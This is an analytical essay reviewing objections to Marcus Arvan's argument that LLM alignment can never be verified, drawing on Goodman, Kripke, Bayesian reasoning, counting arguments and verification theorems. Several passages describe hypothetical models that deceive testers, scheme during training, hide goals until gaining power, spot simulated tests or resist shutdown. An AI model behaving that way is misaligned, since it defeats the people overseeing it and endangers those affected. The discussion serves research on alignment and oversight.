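# Objections to Marcus Arvan's argument that AI alignment is impossible, and the replies

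## Arvan's argument and the responses on record

Marcus Arvan is an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Tampa whose other work is mostly on moral cognition, rational decision-making and political behaviour. He argues that no amount of research could ever show a large language model (LLM) to be safe. An LLM is a neural network that is trained on huge quantities of text and generates text, or takes actions when run as an agent. Arvan set out the argument in *'Interpretability' and 'Alignment' Are Fool's Errands*, published in *AI & Society* in late 2024. Scientific American ran a popular version, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan 2025), as an opinion piece on 27 January 2025. Live Science also ran the piece, under the title *If any AI became 'misaligned' then the system would hide it*.

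*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) reports that alignment usually means the goal of making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. Philosophers disagree about whose values and which intentions, but Arvan's argument doesn't depend on the answer. If everyone agreed on the target, an aligned model would be one that reliably acts in line with it. Reliability is the most important part of this definition, because a model that behaves well in every test but badly once it controls a power grid is not aligned.

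A model's learned function, the rule from situations to behaviour that it acquired in training, determines how it behaves in a new situation. No programmer writes this rule. Training adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, until the outputs score well, and researchers then have to find out what rule the network has learned. They can watch the outputs, for instance by "red teaming", which means trying to provoke the model into misbehaving. They can also study the network's internals through mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes as trying to explain how neural networks work by uncovering their underlying causal mechanisms. Researchers in this field test such explanations by intervening on the network's components.

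### Grue and quus

Arvan's case against both methods rests on underdetermination, the fact that a body of evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an early example from Descartes, in which a person's sensory experiences would be the same whether an evil demon or a world of rocks and trees caused them.

In 1955 Nelson Goodman published the example that matters most for Arvan. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and "all emeralds are grue" predicts that they will be blue, yet the evidence to date fits both perfectly. Goodman argued that grue can't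 be ruled out just because its definition mentions a date, since a speaker who grew up with *grue* and its mirror image *bleen* would need to mention a date to define green. He still assumed that people are justified in expecting green emeralds, and asked what makes green, and not grue, fit for projecting from past cases to future ones.

Saul Kripke made the same kind of argument about arithmetic in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gives a short version. A person who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer rather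 than 5.

Kripke's sceptic raises a more radical doubt than Goodman did. The next emerald has a colour whether or not anyone can predict it, but the sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which function the person meant. For LLMs, Goodman's milder puzzle seems to matter more in practice. A trained network with fixed parameters will give a definite output for 68 + 57, or a definite distribution of outputs, and the difficulty is predicting it.

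### The argument in four steps

The argument in the abstract of the *AI & Society* paper draws on both puzzles, underdetermination in general, and the theory-ladenness of observation (the idea that what observers report seeing depends partly on the theories they already hold).

1. LLMs are so complex that researchers must interpret their learned functions largely from empirical observation of their outputs and of the network's behaviour.
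2. For every aligned function that such observation appears to confirm, an infinitely larger number of misaligned, time-limited functions fit the same data equally well. A time-limited function is a rule that matches the aligned one until some date or event and departs from it afterwards.
3. So nobody can reliably infer that an LLM, or any part of one, has learned a particular function until the unpredictable future conditions that would reveal it have arrived.
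4. So misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence.

The op-ed illustrates the second step with two functions. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of the model's own goals. Every observation before that midnight fits both. The date has passed without any LLM gaining power over humanity, which rules out that second function but does not weaken the argument, because anyone can write the same function with a later date. Gaining power matters more than the date, and Arvan points out that no safety test has put an LLM in actual control of humanity's affairs. Researchers can only simulate the situation and hope that the results carry over.

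The basic form of step 2 has a short proof. Let f be the truth-telling function, and let t be any moment after the last test. Define a rival function g so that g(x) = f(x) for every situation x that arises before t, and g(x) is a lie for every situation x that arises from t onwards. Then g agrees with f on all the data. There are infinitely many such rivals because t can be any later moment, and more still because a model could misbehave after t in many different ways. The same construction works for systems other than LLMs, including a thermostat.

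The op-ed attributes the difficulty to scale. It compares LLMs with chess, which it says has between 10^111 and 10^123 possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the universe, and says that an LLM with some 1.75 trillion parameters can face an "uncountably large" number of prompts and situations. Taken literally, "uncountably" is wrong. A prompt is a finite string of symbols, so someone could in principle list every possible prompt, and the cap on input length makes the list finite. The network is finite too: if each of 1.75 trillion parameters takes up 16 bits, there are at most 2^(28 trillion) different settings of them. Nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of these, so Arvan's practical point still holds. But the infinitely many rivals in step 2 are mathematical functions in general, and a given network could have learned only finitely many of them.

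Step 2 is the claim that the data are logically consistent with both f and g, and step 3 is the claim that the data give nobody a reliable reason to believe f. To get from step 2 to step 3, Arvan needs an extra assumption, something like the principle that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it rules out rival hypotheses, or at least makes them less likely relative to that hypothesis. Goodman accepted the counterpart of step 2 for emeralds but rejected the counterpart of step 3. Step 4 needs a further assumption, because a count of functions doesn't by itself give a probability.

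The op-ed makes a second argument that the abstract doesn't mention. Arvan writes that LLMs know when someone is testing them and engage in deception, including about their own capacities. A model with misaligned goals would do best to hide them, so people would probably find out only after it had hidden them long enough to cause harm. This may well be a good reason for worry, but it is hard to reconcile with step 3. If observation can't establish what a model has learned, it can't establish that models have learned to deceive their testers for strategic reasons. Arvan can still hold that one lie refutes "this model always tells the truth", even though no number of true statements confirms it. The chatbot threats and insults that open the op-ed count against alignment in this way. But "the model lied on these occasions" is a much weaker claim than "the model hides its goals until it has power",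 and the second claim has grue-like rivals of its own.

The four steps are open to different kinds of objection. Step 1 already counts the network's internal behaviour as one more thing to observe, which lets Arvan dismiss Anthropic's work on mapping the concepts inside a model. "Can looking inside a model settle what tests cannot?" examines whether that is fair, and whether internal evidence can distinguish between functions that step 2 treats as equally supported. "Does the argument apply equally to humans?" covers the move from step 2 to step 3, since the evidence that people behave well is also limited to the past. "Must safety evidence rule out every misaligned function?" covers step 4 and the standard of evidence that step 3 assumes.

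### Who has responded

Very few people have publicly answered Arvan directly. The only known direct discussion is the thread of 133 comments under Slashdot's *AI Is Too Unpredictable To Behave According To Human Goals*, a post with long extracts from the op-ed submitted by an anonymous reader. Slashdot is a technology news site, and its commenters write as general readers, not as alignment researchers. Much of the thread consists of jokes and politics. There is also no known reply by Arvan to any critic, though a comment on a blog or forum could easily have been missed.

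The most pointed complaint in the thread is about the word "proof". The op-ed says five times that Arvan's proof "shows" something, and then once that it "suggests" that only police, military and social incentives can make LLMs behave adequately. Several commenters objected to "suggests" because a proof is supposed to establish its conclusion. One of them, who noted that the paper was behind a paywall, thought that talk of proof in such matters turns people away from scientific results. Another wrote that science can prove claims false but not true, and that scientists accept the rest provisionally until contrary evidence turns up.

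This seems partly right as a complaint about the op-ed's wording. Step 2 is a proof in the version given above, but the five things the op-ed says it shows go well beyond it. They include the claims that Anthropic has not mapped the mind of a model and that a misaligned model would probably hide for just long enough to do harm. The second is a prediction about how models reason, and constructing rival functions could not establish it.

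Arvan agrees with the commenter that evidence can refute alignment but never prove it, which is close to his whole case. He rejects the other half of the commenter's point about science, that we can accept a hypothesis provisionally. But engineers provisionally accept that a bridge will stand, on finite evidence and with infinitely many grue-like hypotheses about steel unrefuted. If they may do so, Arvan has to explain why LLM developers may not. The commenter doesn't take the argument this far, but it is a more serious difficulty for Arvan than the choice between "shows" and "suggests".

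Other commenters address the argument more briefly. One says that LLMs are just auto-complete and so can't be training themselves to deceive. Another replies that this doesn't disprove Arvan's argument, since a system without a mind is still dangerous once somebody connects its outputs to drones. The reply is correct, and steps 1 to 3 don't depend on any assumption about minds. A third commenter suspects that Arvan has merely rediscovered instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as resources and power. But that thesis predicts what advanced AI systems will do, while Arvan denies in his third step that anyone can make such predictions reliably. Commenters also question how anyone could punish an LLM, and remark that humans are also too unpredictable to behave according to human goals.

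Much of the scholarly work on the impossibility of alignment does not need Arvan's argument, because it starts from results like Alan Turing's proof that no general method can decide whether any given program will ever stop, a task known as the halting problem. One commenter recalls joking to a computer scientist that alignment is harder than the halting problem. She answered that of course it is, because the halting problem at least has special cases with solutions. Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argued in November 2026 that alignment is not solvable, in a paper that relies on theorems about computation and does not list Arvan among its references. One of those theorems, a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal, shows that for architectures that can run any program, it is undecidable whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible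 input. Agarwal also shows that finite observations cannot in general certify such a property when the range of inputs has no bound.

That second result is the closest published result to Arvan's third step, but it is considerably more modest. It rules out a general certificate but leaves open how probable alignment could be on good evidence. Großmann also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Arvan's conclusion excludes both possibilities, since on his account the evidence never makes alignment even likely, for a whole model or for one of its parts.

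## Does the argument apply equally to humans?

The Slashdot commenter who said humans are also too unpredictable added that luckily our societies already allow for this. The commenter didn't develop the point, but it can be developed into what is probably the most damaging objection to Arvan. All four steps of his argument seem to work just as well if a person replaces the LLM.

Suppose a nurse has looked after patients well for thirty years. Nobody wrote the rule that governs the nurse's conduct, so colleagues have to work it out from what they see and hear. Their evidence fits "care for patients" and "care for patients until next Tuesday, then poison them" equally well, and there is another rule like the second for every later date. By step 3, nobody has a reliable reason to trust the nurse, and by step 4, the nurse is far more likely to be a future poisoner than not. Hardly anyone would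 accept either conclusion. Since step 2 is true of the nurse, the mistake must be in what Arvan infers from it, and that inference is also invalid when applied to LLMs.

The op-ed's appeal to scale doesn't distinguish LLMs from people, who would be the harder case if complexity were the obstacle. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections between its neurons, far more than the op-ed's LLM has parameters, and people can find themselves in at least as many situations as a chatbot can.

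The objection extends beyond people to all induction. Gravity has worked every year so far, but that record also fits the theory that it will stop next year. If underdetermination alone were a reason for distrust, physics and medicine would be futile too.

So Arvan needs a reason why LLMs are special. A defender could say that simple hypotheses tend to be right about nature, whereas training can give a network complicated dispositions that nobody intended and that show up only when circumstances change. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is a claim about what training tends to produce (its inductive bias). Researchers can gather evidence for and against that claim, so an argument that depends on it is no longer a proof from underdetermination.

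Goedecke makes a similar comparison in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether beliefs are physical things in the brain, useful patterns for predicting behaviour, or don't exist, and Goedecke points out that the same dispute arises over the concepts researchers find inside AI models. Very few people think this disagreement should stop anyone from trying to interpret humans. This only partly supports the objection, because Goedecke is asking what it means for a concept to be in a brain, while Arvan is asking what a person will do next.

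### Goodman's and Kripke's answers

Goodman thought that "green" beats "grue" because it is better *entrenched*. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or another predicate that picks out the same things, to make predictions about new cases. When two hypotheses fit all the evidence but disagree about the next case, Goodman's rule is to drop the one whose predicates are much less entrenched. People have projected "green" many times, and almost nobody has projected "grue". Entrenchment doesn't prove that the next emerald will be green. Goodman aimed to describe the practice that separates good inductions from bad ones, and he didn't think induction needed any deeper guarantee.

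Goodman's rule seems to apply to LLMs too, though he wrote nothing about them. "Honest" is an entrenched predicate and "honest until midnight on 1 January 2030" is not, so the rule discards the second hypothesis about a model just as it does about a nurse. One could reply that "honest" became entrenched through its use for people, and that nobody knows whether it suits machines. Goedecke thinks such words already work for AI, and gives the example that OpenAI's GPT-4o is more obsequious than its o3. But Goodman also gave weight to background generalisations. If every bag in a stack has so far held marbles of a single colour, one red marble from a new bag is good evidence that the rest of that bag is red. People have an enormous number of past cases behind their judgements of human character, but only a few years of cases for LLMs.

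This defence has a bigger gap. The op-ed's misaligned function mentions gaining power as well as a date, and "behaves well until in power" is nothing like grue, because it describes a familiar kind of person. People have predicted for centuries that some of their rulers and colleagues would turn out to be opportunists, and they have often been right. Goodman's rule therefore removes the endless supply of rival hypotheses with arbitrary dates, which Arvan's proof depends on, but it leaves the one people fear, that a model will behave well only until it has power. It takes ordinary evidence to tell whether a given model is an opportunist.

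Kripke's answer concedes more to the sceptic. On the view he finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about a person considered alone settles whether that person means plus or quus. Instead, a community counts a child as able to add once the child's answers agree often enough with other people's, and somebody who keeps answering 5 to 68 + 57 loses that standing. A customer who asks a grocer for five apples relies on the grocer to count the same way.

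An LLM can take part in such a practice up to a point. Users check its sums, developers correct it, and people say that a model can add for much the same reasons they say a child can. But Kripke explains what entitles a community to say this, and the entitlement lasts only as long as the answers keep agreeing. That is good enough for sums, because someone can correct the first wrong answer. If the model controls a power grid, the correction might come too late. The practice also depends on the fact that people with similar brains and upbringings tend to extend a concept to new cases in the same way. A model could agree with them on every case they check and still have learned a different concept. Goodman's answer seems the more useful of the two for LLMs.

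### Policing as an alternative to alignment

Arvan himself compares AI with people. His Scientific American op-ed concludes that LLMs can be made to behave adequately only in the way humans are, through police, military and social practices that reward aligned behaviour, deter misaligned behaviour and "realign those who misbehave". According to the description of *AI is Uncontrollable* (2025), an Ethical Machines podcast episode with Arvan as the guest, people can't know how AI will act in the wild, just as they can't know how their children will act once they leave the house, so nobody should give an AI more control than they would give an individual person.

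This amounts to accepting that the argument covers humans and denying that this is absurd. People can't be sure how others will behave, and they manage because they don't rely on prediction alone. The position is coherent, but it makes the claim of impossibility much weaker. If police, courts and social pressure give enough assurance to let some people fly airliners, then enough assurance doesn't require ruling out every time-limited rule they might be following. If the same practices would work for LLMs, then adequately aligned LLMs are possible. It would still be impossible to certify a model from evidence about the model alone, without outside checks. But readers of the op-ed's claim that safe and aligned LLMs "can never be achieved" will surely take it to mean more than that.

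The proposal also conflicts with step 3. If an LLM has responded to incentives so far, its record fits both "respond to incentives" and "respond to incentives until strong enough to ignore them". If step 3 is sound, nobody could learn that policing works on LLMs, or even on people. If people can learn this from experience, step 3 is false. Arvan could recommend policing as a precaution, with no promise that it will work, but the op-ed presents it as the way to achieve adequate behaviour.

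The angriest commenter in the Slashdot thread put the practical question most directly, asking how anyone could incentivise or punish an LLM, and whether Arvan would threaten it with prison or the death penalty. LLMs don't have to find food and shelter and don't seek mates, the commenter wrote, and these are fierce motivators for humans. Others replied that prison could mean shutting the model down for a time, death could mean destroying the model and all its data, and military action could mean sending humans to switch off the machines. Another commenter would jail the people who own or deploy the model, reasoning that a carriage driver goes to jail if the horse kills someone.

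These answers work in different ways. Switching a model off stops it whatever its goals are. Threatening to switch it off affects its behaviour only if it has goals that a shutdown would frustrate, though it needn't feel hunger or fear. Jailing the deployers is the easiest to put into practice, but it acts on companies. It works largely by giving them a reason to find out whether their models are safe, which Arvan says they can't do. "Realign" is the most awkward part of the proposal because the obvious way to realign a model is to retrain it, and according to the op-ed itself, deception persists through safety training.

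Deterrence has a further limit that matters more. Suppose that an agent gains G if it misbehaves and gets away with it, loses L if someone catches and punishes it, and puts the probability of punishment at p. The threat deters it only if

pL > (1 − p)G.

A penalty larger than a ninth of the gain is enough at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.01 the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. An agent that expected to have power over the police afterwards would put p close to zero, so no ordinary penalty would be large enough. Yet the case that motivates Arvan's argument is an LLM that turns on people as soon as it gains power over them.

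*Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025), an essay about human and AI alignment in general, finds the same limit among humans. People keep each other in line without reading each other's minds, but only where they have roughly equal power, belong to a wider society and really respond to feedback. Authoritarian regimes suppress the dissent that would correct them, and sociopaths only seem to respond to social norms. Disapproval and exclusion work on individuals partly because no single human can overpower society. The podcast's rule that an AI should have no more control than one person is therefore easier to defend than the op-ed's reliance on policing, because the rule protects the balance of power that policing depends on.

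### Differences between people and models

Even if the argument's logic applies equally to nurses and LLMs, there is more evidence about how nurses will behave. People share a biology, so they can start from what tempts them when working out what might tempt a colleague. They also have a very long record of what makes humans lie, steal and keep promises. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* illustrates how much people normally take this background for granted with a story about an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or reference checks and must judge the candidates, who apply for all sorts of reasons, only by an interview or work trial the child devises. An experienced board would choose better from the same candidates because it knows more about people, so the child's trouble is a lack of background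 knowledge, not grue. Developers who test an LLM are arguably closer to the child's position than to the board's.

In other ways, models are easier to check than people. Developers can run a model through a million variations of the same situation, return it to an exact earlier state, and inspect its internals, though it is unclear how useful that inspection will be. They can also give it a false date to test how it would behave later, which they can't do with an emerald. A network with fixed parameters has no clock, and its response depends on its input and perhaps some random sampling. If it had learned to tell the truth until midnight on 1 January 2026, a tester in 2025 could have entered a later date and seen it start lying.

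That trick doesn't work against every rival. A model might recognise a fake date, and a simulated seizure of power may not be convincing enough to trigger the behaviour that a real one would. The trick also fails for systems that keep learning after release, and the op-ed mentions misaligned concepts that an LLM "may learn later". But it means that data about a model, unlike data about emeralds, needn't stop at the present day.

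An AI model can be copied, which makes it easier to test but also makes its failures worse. Human institutions rely on people failing separately. If ten officers must all agree before a missile launches, and each has an independent 1% chance of going rogue, the chance that all ten do is 10^-20. Ten copies of one model that receive the same information may well all go rogue together, and then the chance stays near 1%. So a limit of one person's worth of control would have to apply to all copies of a model combined, and companies would want a model that serves millions of users to have far more control than that.

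### Arvan's earlier work on human morality

Arvan's earlier papers suggest a more specific difference between people and machines. *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* (2018) presents a trilemma about how an AI should interpret moral rules. If programmers fix a strict reading, the AI will act mechanically. Arvan's example is the robot in the film *I, Robot* that rescues a man from a car crash and leaves a child behind because the child's odds of survival are slightly lower. If programmers allow a flexible reading, the AI may find loopholes that "justify" abhorrent acts. If the AI learns its readings from human behaviour, it becomes too unpredictable and will probably reproduce human failings on a larger scale.

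Arvan argues that people escape the trilemma by "mental time-travel". They imagine different possible pasts and futures, which leads them to negotiate with each other over what a rule requires, and to renegotiate later, in a six-step process. This resembles Kripke's communal practice in that people settle how a rule applies by dealing with each other. Arvan concludes that an AI built on this psychology would, with its greater processing power, plausibly solve the problem more reliably than humans do and make better moral choices by humans' own standards.

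That is hard to reconcile with the later argument. The 2018 paper is about what would make an AI behave well, and the later one is about whether anybody could tell that it does, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But step 4 makes misalignment far more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence. If that is right, it can't also be plausible that an AI with this design would behave better than people.

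Arvan was less hopeful by the time of *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022), which considers three kinds of AI. The first follows moral rules without understanding them as people do, and so could behave monstrously. If its programmers told it to ignore any preference for the suffering of others, and defined suffering by signs of distress such as screaming and weeping, it would plausibly free every prisoner and stop parents from sending children to their rooms. The second kind understands morality somewhat as people do but corrects for their errors, and correcting some errors may magnify others. The third kind has a human-like moral psychology. It would probably repeat human moral failures, and it would also plausibly be a conscious being with its own interests and will, and a claim to rights and freedoms similar to ours.

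This third kind raises what Arvan calls the New Control Problem of how to ensure that humans and human-like AIs exert a morally appropriate amount of control over each other. This seems to be a problem for the policing proposal. Incentives work best on an agent with interests, but if an LLM had morally important interests, deleting it as a punishment would need the kind of justification that executing a person does. The conflict is only partial. People have rights, and societies still police them through trials and proportionate penalties. A system could also avoid shutdown because shutdown obstructs its goals, without being conscious. Rights would more clearly rule out much of what makes models easier to check than people, such as testing them without limit, deceiving them about their situation and searching their internals without consent.

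The 2022 paper's claims about power are a bigger problem for the proposal. Arvan argues there that a solution to the New Control Problem would at least require what Hume and Rawls called the circumstances of justice, the background conditions that make fair cooperation possible and necessary. For both philosophers, these include a rough equality of power, so that no party can dominate the rest. Arvan expects this equality to be far harder to achieve with human-like AIs than it already is among humans, because the AIs would be so much more capable. Deterrence requires much the same equality, so anyone who accepts the 2022 paper should expect policing to fail with the most capable systems.

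## Must safety evidence rule out every misaligned function?

Engineers accept a bridge when finite evidence shows that the chance of collapse is small enough for the traffic it will carry, without claiming that it can never fall. Arvan seems to hold AI developers to a stricter standard, on which a safety test is worthless as long as some misaligned function still fits the results. One objection is that verification comes in degrees, so proving that certainty is impossible doesn't rule out high confidence.

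Nobody is known to have raised this objection to Arvan in print, but people have raised it against similar arguments. A commenter on *AI alignment as a translation problem* grants that a sceptical argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine rules out literally 100% certainty that an AI is aligned, but sees no other tangible connection to the problem. Even the most pessimistic writers on AI tend to accept a graded standard. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. He argues that current techniques aren't on course to meet even a much lower standard, an AI that doesn't almost certainly kill everyone. A commenter on that list offers Arvan's paper as proof that Yudkowsky is right, and says that reliable alignment is no more possible than squaring a circle. That comparison treats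 alignment as a question of proof, though Yudkowsky was writing about odds.

Arvan's answer to the all-or-nothing objection is step 4, the claim that misalignment stays far more probable than alignment however much evidence comes in. If that is true, a graded standard doesn't help, because testing never raises a model's score on it. This is why he claims in Scientific American that safety testing can at best create an illusion of progress. The objection therefore succeeds only if step 4 is false.

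### From a count to a probability

Step 4 is a counting argument that misalignment is more probable because misaligned functions outnumber aligned ones. This reasoning works for a lottery, where most tickets lose and each ticket has the same chance, but nothing guarantees that learned functions are equally probable. If there are infinitely many distinct rivals, one for each later day, they can't all be equally probable, because equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1 and zero probabilities would add up to 0. Anyone who includes infinitely many rivals must therefore give nearly all of them tiny probabilities.

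Suppose, then, that "always truthful" starts with a probability of 1/2, and "starts lying on day n" with a probability of 1/2^(n+1). The rivals get 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which together make up the other half. After N honest days, every rival that was due to lie by day N is out, and the remaining ones hold 1/2^(N+1) between them. Bayes' rule then gives

P(always truthful after N honest days) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2^(N+1)) = 1/(1 + 2^-N).

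At N = 10 this is 1024/1025, or about 99.9%. Infinitely many rivals still fit the data, as many as on the first day, but their combined probability is less than 0.1%.

Arvan is right that an honest day doesn't change the odds between "always truthful" and "starts lying next year", since it is equally likely under both. The probability of "always truthful" still rises, because honest days eliminate other hypotheses that had most of the probability.

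The starting numbers are invented, and a pessimist could choose worse ones. If "always truthful" starts at one in a thousand and the rivals divide the rest in the same proportions, ten honest days bring it to about 51% and twenty bring it to 99.9%. The answer is more sensitive to how quickly the weights shrink. If the starting probability is again 1/2, but the surviving rivals' share falls as 1/(N + 1) instead of halving every day, the probability after N days is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 92% after ten days and doesn't reach 99.9% until day 998. But as long as "always truthful" starts above zero and the rivals differ only in their dates, enough honest days will push it arbitrarily close to 1. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from the number of rivals.

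### The rival that no ordinary test reaches

The argument looks much stronger once the rival waits for an event and not for a date. Give "always truthful" a probability of 0.5, all the early switches together 0.4, and "lies on gaining power" 0.1. Tests that eliminate every early switch leave

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83.

If the model behaves the same under both remaining hypotheses until the event itself, nothing before then will raise the figure above 83%, not even a million more honest conversations. Arvan's insight survives in this form, and it is serious. A one-in-six chance that a model will turn on people once it has power is far worse than any risk an engineer would tolerate in a bridge, so someone using a graded standard can reject a model as firmly as Arvan does.

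The ceiling depends on its assumptions, though. If testers simulate a seizure of power, and a model of the dangerous kind has an even chance of being fooled, then a model that passes is truthful with probability 0.5/0.55, or 91%. Repeating the test may add little, since a model that detected the first simulation may detect the others. The ceiling also depends on the 5:1 ratio between the two surviving hypotheses, which could change with evidence about what training tends to produce or about triggers inside the network.

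### Counting arguments and real networks

The best-known attack on counting arguments, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), appeared months before Arvan's paper and responded to Joe Carlsmith's report on "scheming". A model schemes when it plays along with its training so that it can pursue other goals later. Carlsmith had reasoned that a very wide range of goals would give a model a motive to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, training should tend to produce schemers, other things equal.

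Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should never generalise. One network learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give nonsense answers to the remaining sums, yet the network learned to do sums it had never seen. Networks can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data, and these usually had parameters close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks because it has a strong inductive bias, which simply counting functions leaves out.

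The addition example is close to a laboratory version of Kripke's quus, and it is good evidence against step 4 as a general rule. It is weaker evidence about how a model would behave with power, because the new sums were much like the old ones, while running a power grid would be unlike anything in the model's training. An honest model and an opportunist would both generalise well to everything people can safely test. Belrose and Pope put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems too confident on this evidence. They briefly give other reasons, such as that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. But control of a country's infrastructure is arguably not a subtle cue.

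Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle that resembles Arvan's. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because both snap at the same things. Belrose and Pope answer that selection, like training, only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That answer works for frogs, which keep meeting flies, but less well for a model that has never been in its most dangerous situation.

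Several replies to Belrose and Pope try to repair the counting argument. One, which other commenters credit to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is to count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, comments under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent, because a short specification leaves spare bits that can take any value. Byrnes argues that once a model is able to scheme, almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training, since giving the right answers is the best way to protect the goal, but concedes that if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting provides negligible evidence of doom. Another reply is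 that networks stopped overfitting (memorising their data without learning the pattern) because people spent years finding methods that prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

These replies make the counting argument more plausible, but they don't justify step 4. Arvan counts functions, which Hubinger's version no longer does. Byrnes's version depends on what models can do and how training works, so evidence about either could weaken it, whereas step 4 is supposed to hold whatever the evidence.

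There is also no neutral way to count. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means picking two endpoints on the circle, 1/2 if it means picking a point along a radius, and 1/4 if it means picking the chord's midpoint inside the circle. A commenter objected that friendly goals will be rare on almost any way of counting that doesn't build them in. The post's author replied that legs would be rare among all possible strings of DNA that produce something as clever as a mouse, yet evolution regularly produces clever animals with legs. The reply shows that a selection process can regularly produce something that is rare among the possibilities, but it gives no reason to think current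 training does this for honesty. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers really train models.

### The exchange over Occam's razor

The dispute came up again in 2025, in comments about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An essay defending the book's argument compared a trained AI to one of many complicated shapes that would all pass the same test. Its author ran out of time to address an objection that began "but what about Occam". The objection is that Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses, so training would most likely return the simple shape rather than one of the complicated ones.

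One critic replied that this can't be an afterthought. On the best current account, networks generalise because training is biased towards simple functions, so a pessimist has to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be misaligned. The essay's author agreed that the bias is real but doubted that it is strong enough, and thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who says the training data determines safe behaviour. Another participant pointed out that a simple function needn't be an aligned one. The critic had never said it would be, and agreed that aligning a superintelligence is hard. By the end they mostly disagreed about whether the essay's argument was good.

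Occam's razor, like Goodman's rule, is a good reply to Arvan when the misaligned function depends on an arbitrary date. "Tell the truth until noon on 3 May 2031" takes longer to specify than "tell the truth", so a bias towards simplicity gives it less weight. But "say whatever people will approve of" is about as short as "tell the truth" and fits much of the same training data, even though the two lead to different behaviour when people can no longer check the answers.

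In a video-game experiment called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The result supports both camps, because good scores concealed the wrong goal, but a small change in the data was enough to separate it from the intended one, even though many strange functions also fitted the new data. However, somebody had to think of moving the coin, and nobody can give an LLM real power over humanity in two percent of its training data.

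### What the impossibility theorems leave open

The theorem that Großmann relies on is part of a trilemma in Agarwal's *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (2026). The trilemma is that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), general (it covers every possible input and accepts every aligned system) and tractable (its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system) all at once.

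Agarwal argues that a check can have any two of the properties of being sound, general and fast. An exhaustive check of a simple network is sound and general, but it can take exponentially long. For architectures that can run any program, the undecidability result rules out a check that is both sound and general. A check over a limited range of inputs can be sound and fast. Scoring systems with a model trained on human ratings is fast and general, but it will sometimes pass a misaligned system.

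The proof has three parts. The first is the computational difficulty of checking every input, which already shows that a sound and general procedure can't be fast, given the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. The second part looks faulty, though the impossibility doesn't depend on it. It needs two networks that give identical outputs on every input while only one of them is aligned, but the evidence Agarwal cites is about models that agree on their training data and diverge later. Two networks with the same outputs everywhere would also behave identically after any change of circumstances. The third part, the limit on finite observations, is nearly the same as Arvan's step 2, with inputs in place of dates, since two systems can agree on every query that a fast procedure has time to make and still differ elsewhere.

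Agarwal recommends combining bounded and probabilistic assurance, which the trilemma leaves possible. For example, if a model passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will meet in use, developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in a thousand of those situations. The tests don't show how it would behave in other situations, such as after gaining power. Developers could also use a procedure that wrongly rejects most aligned systems, provided that it approves something useful and never approves a dangerous model.

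Agarwal, however, raises a difficulty for the engineering comparison. Engineers measure how far a device departs from a defined target, but alignment has no agreed formal one, so Agarwal considers "99% aligned" meaningless. Agarwal seems right about degrees of alignment, but a developer can still be 99% confident that a model won't do something specific, such as switch off its own monitoring.

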